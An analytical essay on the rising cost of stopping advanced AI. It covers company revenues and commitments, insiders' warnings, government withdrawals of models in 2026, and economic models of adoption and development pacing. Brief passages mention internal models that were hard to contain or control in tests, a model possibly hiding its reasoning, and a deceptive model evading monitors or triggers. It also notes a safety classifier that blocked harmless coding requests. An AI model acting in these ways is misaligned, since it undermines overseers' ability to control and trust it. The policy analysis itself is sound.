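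Over the year, Anthropic's revenue doubled about every 3.3 months. Growth then slowed to 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, or a doubling every 5.4 months. Even at this slower pace, revenue would be about twice as large if a warning sign came six months late, and between four and five times as large if it came a year late. Problems are therefore cheapest to find in the early months of rapid growth, when a company has the least experience of its product in use.

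However, revenue is a poor measure of the cost of stopping. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Lower prices also make it easier for customers to use AI in more of their work, so revenue can fall while their dependence on AI grows.

The cost of a withdrawal also depends on what else the customer can use. In an invented example, a firm pays $1 million a year for a model that does $3 million worth of work, so it gains $2 million. A rival's model would do $2.7 million worth for $0.9 million, a gain of $1.8 million. If a regulator withdraws only the first model, the firm loses $0.2 million a year plus the cost of switching. If the regulator withdraws both, the firm loses the full $2 million. The first model's revenue is $1 million in both cases, so revenue alone doesn't show how much the firm would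 lose.

Stopping one company can thus be fairly cheap even when stopping the industry would be very expensive. But a danger that comes from general capability would probably affect several companies' models at about the same time, so the cost of stopping the industry is more relevant to the common-source claim.

Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The $895.4 billion equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate and is about six times the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit that the company could draw on at the end of September. Anthropic will therefore have to pay for most of its commitments from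 future sales or new investment.

These commitments matter most if a company stops training new models. A company that promises to pay for data centres on the assumption that each model will outsell the last could get into serious financial trouble if it stopped improving its models, even if the current one stayed on the market. Stopping then becomes expensive years before the models exist and anyone can test them.

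Society would lose much less than $895 billion if training stopped. Much of that money is for computing that hasn't been delivered yet, and other customers could use some of the data centres. Anthropic could also use more of its computing power to run existing models. It might still have to pay its suppliers, but part of its loss would then be their income. The commitments are therefore a better guide to how strongly the company and its suppliers would resist a halt than to how much society would lose.

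### The warnings of 2026

Warnings from inside the leading companies became much more explicit as these sums grew. Buntz (2026) reports in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that Anthropic said on 5 June it would be good for the world to have the option to slow AI development. The company had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

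In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to pace its most advanced work. Anthropic's head of alignment quoted the essay and wrote that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI's chief scientist also proposed industry-wide limits on AI development. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. Amodei repeated his concern about the pace when Anthropic went public.

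Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The warning is weak evidence on its own, because a company has legal reasons to list anything that could go wrong. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in the filing and was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

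The most specific warning came on 24 November. More than two dozen sources told Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. The sources were anonymous, and their fears don't measure how often the models misbehave. But they were describing tests that outsiders couldn't see, and people with jobs and shares in a company have little obvious reason to exaggerate a problem that could delay its products.

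These events fit the timing version well in one respect. The clearest public warnings came in the second half of 2026, when Anthropic's quarterly revenue had already grown 12-fold in a year and the company had committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Anyone who waited for the people building AI to say it was moving too fast would have waited until slowing down was very expensive.

But the November warning concerned unreleased models, so holding them back would not have interrupted any customer's work. The leading companies therefore have early warning about their next products, though they may already have made financial promises that depend on selling them.

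So far the companies have mostly chosen responses that require them to give up less. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed to the model whose training it had delayed. Anthropic also said it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Mowshowitz reads its filing as a more limited commitment, in which Anthropic will let outside evaluators work within the company but won't follow the rest of its proposals for pacing development unless the whole industry does.

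Money can also affect how people interpret a warning. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes research on fisheries in which nobody knows how many fish can be caught sustainably. Political pressure favours optimistic estimates, so fleets overfish even under laws meant to prevent it. An ambiguous test result for an AI model leaves similar room for optimism. If one engineer thinks the model deliberately hid its reasoning and another thinks it merely wrote a bad summary, a company with a release date has a reason to prefer the second explanation.

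One remedy is for governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider their policies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, recommends that they set concrete triggers, such as AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

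Agreeing on triggers beforehand makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But both examples are also commercial milestones. Many customers are waiting to buy an AI that can finish a software project lasting several weeks, so the trigger would prompt governments to reconsider just as demand was about to jump. A trigger based on behaviour, such as a model evading its monitors in a certain share of tests, would be less closely tied to sales, although a deceptive model might avoid setting it off.

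### Two withdrawals in 2026

Two cases from 2026 show how quickly organisations can stop using an advanced model. In neither did a proven danger cause the withdrawal.

The US Department of Defense signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025. Claude became the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, where staff used it to analyse intelligence, plan operations and write software. Anthropic then refused to remove restrictions it considered necessary to prevent mass surveillance and misuse in autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to do so (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*).

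After less than eight months of use, Claude was hard to remove. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report from March, describes staff who delayed the change because they hoped the two sides would settle. Some went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Palantir had used Claude to build parts of its Maven software, which helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets, and would have to rebuild those parts. The head of one government contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicts that retraining the people who relied on Claude will take much longer than replacing the model.

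By mid-June, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). In September it still had classified work to move and planned to finish by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The process took just over seven months, about five weeks longer than planned but less time than the contractor had predicted.

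It took those seven months to replace one company's AI with another's, and Google, OpenAI and xAI all had models ready to take over. If the problem had affected every advanced model, the Pentagon would have had to return much of the work to people, some of whom might no longer have known how to do it. Seven months would also be far too long if a model were causing harm.

The department now plans to use several suppliers, which follows Collingridge's advice to keep options open. This makes it easier to drop any one model but doesn't reduce dependence on AI as a whole. To reduce that dependence, an organisation would have to keep enough trained staff and older software to work without AI, and pay for both even in years when it doesn't need them.

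The June export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market much faster. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, three days after the model's release, and the company announced the withdrawal the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that all its other models would stay available, so customers could return to the model they had used the previous week. Few had had time to build anything that only Fable could run. A company can stop a model on its own servers almost immediately, but the Pentagon took longer because of the work that people had built around the model.

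But the evidence behind the order was poor. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic later found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government did lift the restrictions.

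Stopping early, while dependence is low, means acting on weaker evidence, so some early stops will turn out to be mistakes. This one did relatively little harm because it came early, but defenders temporarily lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software, and the classifier that Anthropic added afterwards blocked harmless coding requests more often. A few more false alarms might also make companies and officials slower to act on a real one.

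### Whether clearer signs make people more willing to stop

Stopping does not necessarily become less likely as it becomes more expensive, because the evidence for it may grow faster than the cost. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds this pattern in pollution control. Supporters of regulation often fail in their first attempt or two. Their argument gets easier to win as the number of cars or factories grows, because the damage becomes harder to dispute and engineers develop cheaper ways to reduce it. Regulation did largely catch up with dirty cars, although millions were on the road before anyone started cleaning them up.

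A simple rule shows when this reply works. If stopping would prevent a disaster completely, it is worth the cost when:

**chance of disaster × harm > stopping cost**

Suppose the disaster would do $5 trillion of harm, and the cost of stopping rises from $10 billion to $120 billion in a year. At first, stopping is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%, but a year later the chance has to be above 2.4%. If people initially put the chance at 0.1%, they carry on. If a frightening incident then raises their estimate to 5%, they stop, even though stopping now costs 12 times as much.

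The outcome is different if the new evidence is ambiguous and raises their estimate only to 1%. A year earlier, that would have been more than enough to justify stopping, but now it isn't. Delay therefore raises the standard of evidence for stopping. A dramatic accident might still persuade people to stop, but a worrying pattern in laboratory tests might not, even though it would have done so when stopping meant giving up less.

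The rule also treats society as one decision-maker, but stopping would hurt some people and benefit others. Anthropic's investors and suppliers know they would lose a great deal from a halt. Most of the people it would save from a disaster will never follow the debate, and none of them know they would be saved. Stopping can therefore be clearly worthwhile for society and still fail politically, unless the danger frightens people as much as nuclear accidents do.

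*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warned that the opportunity to set up effective rules for AI "may not remain open indefinitely". If rules already exist when a warning comes, officials could act much more easily, because they wouldn't have to find legal authority and political support at the same time. The June order suggests that the US government is willing to stop a leading company's product when alarmed, but it doesn't show that the government would do the same for a model that hospitals, banks and the military had relied on for a year.

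Pollution control could come late and still work because most of the damage built up gradually. Los Angeles had time to learn where its smog came from and then demand cleaner cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that letting regulation catch up counts as a success only if nature doesn't suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. If the first unmistakable sign of a dangerous AI is a disaster that nobody can undo, the warning will come too late, even if people are then willing to pay almost anything to stop the AI.

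## How fast to adopt a technology whose harms grow with its productivity

Governments and firms have to decide how fast to adopt AI before anyone knows whether it will cause a disaster. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), presents a model in which the faster a dangerous technology improves, the more slowly society should eventually adopt it, even though each year of delay gives up more output. They assume that the technology's harms grow in proportion to its productivity, which is a mathematical form of the common-source claim.

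### An economy that can switch technologies

The model's economy has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one. Both improve every year, but the new one improves faster. There is some chance of a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses. Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind harms such as disinformation, mass unemployment and AI-aided cyberattacks.

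After a disaster, every sector that still uses the new technology suffers damage each year. Within a sector, a technology that is twice as good does twice as much damage. The amount of damage for a given quality differs between sectors, but it is always large enough that a sector would be better off with the old technology. Some sectors can't go back, however. Schools, for example, might be unable to stop using chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

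Society learns about the danger by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming:

**belief after t years = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)**

Here μ₀ is the initial belief that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if that belief is right. If μ₀ is 20% and λ is 5%, the belief falls to 13% after 10 years without a disaster, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. It therefore makes sense to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as a disaster comes to seem less likely.

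### How much damage is tolerable

A planner acting for the whole of society should switch a sector to the new technology if its damage multiple is below a threshold, L:

**(L − α) / (ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q)) / (μλη) − e^(−q) / (ρ − gO)**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| e^(−q) | The old technology's quality as a share of the new one's | 0.8 |
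| μ | Current belief that a disaster is coming | 0.1 |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if it is coming | 0.05 |
| η | Chance that the sector can't switch back | 0.5 |
| ρ | Yearly rate at which the planner discounts future output | 0.05 |
| gO | Yearly growth in the old technology's quality | 0.02 |
| gN | Yearly growth in the new technology's quality | 0.03 or 0.045 |

If the new technology's current quality is 1, switching gains the sector 0.2 units of output a year. The yearly chance that a disaster strikes and leaves the sector stuck is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1 in 400. The gain justifies the risk if the loss from getting stuck is less than 400 × 0.2, or 80 units. About 26.7 of those units are the old technology's future output, which a stuck sector loses. The planner can therefore accept damage that exceeds the new technology's own output by at most the remaining 53.3 units.

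If that excess starts at 1 and grows by 3% a year, its discounted total is 50. The planner can therefore tolerate a starting excess of 53.3 ÷ 50, or 1.07, which makes L about 2.07. If the excess grows by 4.5% a year, the discounted total is 200, so the tolerable starting excess is 0.27 and L falls to about 1.27. If the damage multiples are spread evenly between 1 and 5, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the planner would use the slower-growing technology in 27% of sectors and the faster-growing one in 7%.

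Faster growth also reduces the share of a technology's total value that a planner gives up by waiting a year to learn more. If output grows by 3% a year and the planner discounts it at 5%, the first year accounts for about 2% of that value. At 4.5% growth, it accounts for only 0.5%, because more of the value lies far in the future.

These figures assume that today's gap in quality stays fixed. Over time, a faster-growing technology also pulls further ahead of the old one, which is a reason to adopt it sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that this can outweigh the extra caution only for a limited period. After that, faster growth always means less adoption. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

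Adoption should also speed up as the perceived probability of disaster falls. At 3% growth, lowering that probability from 20% to 10% raises L from 1.27 to 2.07, and lowering it to 5% raises L to 3.67. In the paper's main example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Part of that delay arises because the two technologies start out equally good, so there is little to gain from switching early. The figures are therefore a poor guide to AI that is already much better than what it replaces.

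### If harm does not keep pace with productivity

To see how much depends on the assumption of proportional damages, suppose instead that a disaster does a fixed amount of damage, d, each year, however good the technology becomes. This calculation varies the paper's model and is not one of its results. It keeps every other figure and assumes that sectors able to switch back do so permanently.

A stuck sector now suffers damage worth 20d in total, since d never grows and the discount rate is 5%. It also keeps producing output with the new technology, worth 50 at 3% growth and 200 at 4.5%. The planner's limit is still 80, so at 3% growth:

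**26.7 − 50 + 20d = 80**

This gives a tolerable d of about 5.2. At 4.5% growth, with 200 in place of 50, the tolerable d rises to about 12.7. Faster growth is now an argument for faster adoption, because a stuck sector's output eventually far exceeds the damage.

| How fast the damage grows | Tolerable starting damage, 3% growth | Tolerable starting damage, 4.5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| As fast as quality | 2.07 | 1.27 |
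| 90% as fast as quality | 2.38 | 2.41 |
| Not at all | 5.17 | 12.67 |

The middle row shows that the paper's conclusion can fail even when harm and productivity rise together. With these figures, faster growth favours caution only if damage grows at least about 90% as fast as quality. That threshold drops to roughly 65% if sectors that switched back can return to the new technology once it is worthwhile. In an appendix to the paper that allows such returns with fixed damages, faster growth also calls for more adoption. Another appendix shows that the effect of faster growth also reverses in sectors where the damage is smaller than the output.

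The argument for slower adoption depends on a demanding form of the common-source assumption. The same traits must produce both value and danger, and the danger must grow nearly as fast as the value and also exceed it. Acemoglu and Lensman think proportional damages are the more natural assumption for AI, because a better model does more harm when someone misuses it. Their reasoning fits hacking much better than fake nude images, where quality matters little.

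### Why firms would adopt too fast

Firms face the same choice as the planner but bear only part of the damage. Suppose a firm's damage multiple is the square root of society's, as in one of the paper's examples, so a sector with a multiple of 4 for society has a multiple of 2 for the firm. At 3% growth, firms adopt wherever their own multiple is below 2.07, or society's is below about 4.27. They therefore adopt in 82% of sectors, compared with the 27% a planner would choose.

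A tax equal to the expected damage that each firm ignores would correct this. For the firm in the example, the tax would be 25% of its output at 3% growth and 100% at 4.5%. But governments rarely know enough to set a different tax for every sector, and a uniform tax can't change the order in which sectors adopt. If AI-generated disinformation is profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy, those companies will be among the first to adopt under any uniform tax.

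Acemoglu and Lensman therefore propose temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors while other sectors use it freely. They prove that such a ban can improve on no regulation whenever firms ignore some of the damage. Regulators would still need to know which sectors are most dangerous, but not exactly how dangerous each one is.

### When only use reveals the harm

In this model, society learns just as much about the danger whether every sector uses the technology or none does. The economist Joshua Gans calls this "lab learning." *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) considers the opposite case, in which harm shows up only when people use AI and wider use reveals it sooner.

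Suppose, with invented figures, that using AI in either of two periods brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, also does damage of 4. A planner values the second period at 90% of the first. If the planner could not learn whether AI is harmful, they should use it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. But full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and the planner can then stop. At a 35% chance of harm, the first period has an expected loss of 0.4, but the second has an expected gain of 0.9 × 65% × 1, or about 0.59. Full use in the first period is therefore worthwhile up to a chance of harm of about 39%.

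If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to weigh what can be learned from using AI against the risk of being stuck with a harmful technology. With the same figures and a 20% chance of harm, the planner should adopt AI in about 69% of the economy at first instead of all of it. At a 28% chance, the best level is about 42%, although it would be zero without learning. The chance to learn from use therefore leads optimistic planners to adopt less at first and some pessimistic planners to adopt more.

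The right model depends on the kind of harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and physical products but poorly when the harm depends on how people respond. Chatbots might demotivate students at first and later give them better personal tutoring, and no laboratory test could show both effects. Learning by use is much harder to justify when the harm could be a disaster that nobody can undo, because the first evidence might be the disaster itself.

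### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In practice people learn both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns in both ways and can never scale back down. The regulator doesn't know how much the firm has learned or exactly what it wants.

They show that limiting how far the firm may scale up at each date gives the best guarantee in the worst case. The regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and changes it as evidence comes in. For example, it might let a diagnostic system into 10% of hospitals this year and 20% next year, but keep it at 10% if worrying results appear. The firm can go more slowly without penalty.

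The limit works even if the firm knows more than the regulator, because the model assumes that the firm is more willing to take risks than society is. Such a firm would go slower than the limit only if it had learned something that would worry society even more, and the limit stops it from going any faster. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would always have reason to keep following.

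The case for a speed limit requires only that harm gets worse with scale if the technology is bad, even if damage isn't proportional to productivity. That makes it more robust than a rule that depends on the growth rate. But the regulator still has to work out the best adoption path from its own beliefs, and the proof doesn't establish how strict the limit should be.

In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looked premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The lack of significant harm is weaker evidence about rare disasters, since years without one may reveal very little about the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo also wrote before the warnings from inside the leading companies.

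### Growth against extinction

If the disaster is human extinction, there is no stuck sector to value and no old technology to return to. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) studies an AI that raises economic growth but might kill everyone. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, whether such an AI is worth using depends crucially on how averse people are to risk and whether the well-being they can get from consumption has a limit.

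A calculation with invented figures shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 8% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that the growth and the risk both end when people stop using it. People who care equally about all future years should keep using AI as long as they would accept a 1% chance of losing everything for 8% more consumption. They should stop when a year of life becomes worth more to them than eight times what they consume that year.

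Suppose a year of life is initially worth five times a year's consumption. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, a year of life becomes worth eight times a year's consumption only when people are 20 times richer. In that case, they should use AI for about 37 years and accept a 31% chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra consumption declines faster as people get richer (a risk aversion of 2 in economists' terms, instead of 1), they should stop after about five years, having accepted a 5% chance. People who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree by decades about how long to use it.

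If growth were faster but yearly risk stayed the same, it would be worth continuing to a higher level of consumption. But if growth and risk both double, as a strict common-source claim might imply, people should stop at the same level of consumption and accept the same total risk, reaching that point in half the time. A common source therefore makes speed irrelevant in this simple case. Speed does matter in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because waiting brings information.

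Greater wealth also increases how much people should spend on safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner would give up more consumption to avoid extinction when AI makes the economy grow faster, because there is more to lose.

Stopping technological progress might not be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) that if a risky technology already exists, further progress can reduce the danger by producing solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety. In their analysis, the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

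### The pacing models of late 2026

Acemoglu and Lensman take the technology's rate of improvement as given and ask how widely to use it. After Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, several economists modelled how fast companies should improve AI. In these models, time is valuable mainly because researchers can use it to make AI safer.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human experts in every field. Gan distinguishes two kinds of danger. State hazard comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model, and it depends on how much capability increases, not how long the increase takes. Safety research reduces both.

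Slowing development does not by itself change step hazard, and it adds months of state hazard. It helps only if safety research, or the faster progress that more computing power later allows, reduces risk by more than those extra months add. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Pausing for a year at the start and using the freed computing power for safety research cuts that chance to 15%. But if safety research achieves nothing, stretching development to 30 months by limiting the computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

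The best time to pause depends on whether lessons from weak models apply to strong ones. If they do, the pause should come at the start. If half the knowledge becomes useless during development and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best pause starts in the tenth month. A pause can also come too late, because by then the current model is dangerous and little development remains for the pause to make safer.

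Safety research also takes computing power from other uses. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), taking it from customers early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. Taking it from capability research instead delays better models. Gan estimates that this delay would be the smaller loss for a company that spends at least 73% of its computing budget on things other than paying customers, as one leading company's accounts suggest it does.

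Competition makes any of this harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three rival laboratories that take 18 months to get through the dangerous period. The common rule that best serves their joint interests would extend that period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Each laboratory races because it wants to win the market and bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. On average, the contest for the market explains 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, so charging laboratories for the harm to others would leave much of the race in place. But Gan assumed the 18 months and chose the strength of the contest to match it, so the model can explain a race but isn't evidence that one is happening.

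A laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan also doesn't expect the White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 to slow the race. The accord requires safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so each laboratory still gains as much as before from going faster.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about self-restraint. Their model has two firms and a safety threshold that advances steadily. When the leading firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is intermediate, they may race or hold back. If it is high, racing is no longer a stable outcome.

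If AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more valuable, companies might slow down without a law requiring it. But they would do so only if they recognised the danger and it threatened their own profits, not just other people. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Disclosing unreleased models is therefore useful even to the companies that would have to do it.

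### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

The best-supported assumption, based on long experience with pollution and unsafe products, is that firms ignore some of the harm they cause. There is also good evidence that people learn about AI from both tests and use, so a model that allows only one kind of learning will be misleading about some harms.

The evidence that better AI does more harm is mixed. More capable models have brought higher stakes but no steady rise in misbehaviour, and nobody has shown that damage grows close to 90% as fast as productivity. Acemoglu and Lensman's conclusion about growth could therefore hold for cyberattacks but not for AI as a whole.

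Lock-in happens but may not be permanent. The Pentagon replaced Claude in about seven months, although with other AI. In the original example, locked-in sectors never escape. If they escaped after ten years, the tolerable damage multiple would be about 9.1 at 3% growth and 8.5 at 4.5%, so the growth rate would hardly affect it. Much of the case for slowing adoption as AI improves faster therefore depends on harm that lasts for generations.

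The numbers in the main model are mostly guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman took the growth advantage from a consulting firm's forecast and set the chance of disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assumed a 50% chance of getting stuck with the technology and an average wait of 20 years for a disaster. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which is 4% in their example. RAND's simulated economy of AI agents grew by an average of 5.8% a year, so the model can't cover some of the futures in which the speed of adoption matters most.

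Two other assumptions in the economic model look doubtful for AI. The first is that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. AI companies fund new models partly from sales, so slower adoption would probably slow improvement too. The second is that the danger is a single fixed fact, which years without a disaster gradually rule out. But companies keep releasing new AI models, and a safe record with one is only weak evidence about the next. The planner's estimate of the chance of disaster might then rise with each release instead of steadily falling, and the planner might never reach the point where adoption should speed up.

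The pacing models depend on even less certain figures. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whereas surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10% for catastrophe. Gan's results on whether a regulator can limit both risk and delay don't depend on the chance of catastrophe, but they depend on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both the risk ceiling and the one-year limit on delay in the main scenario.
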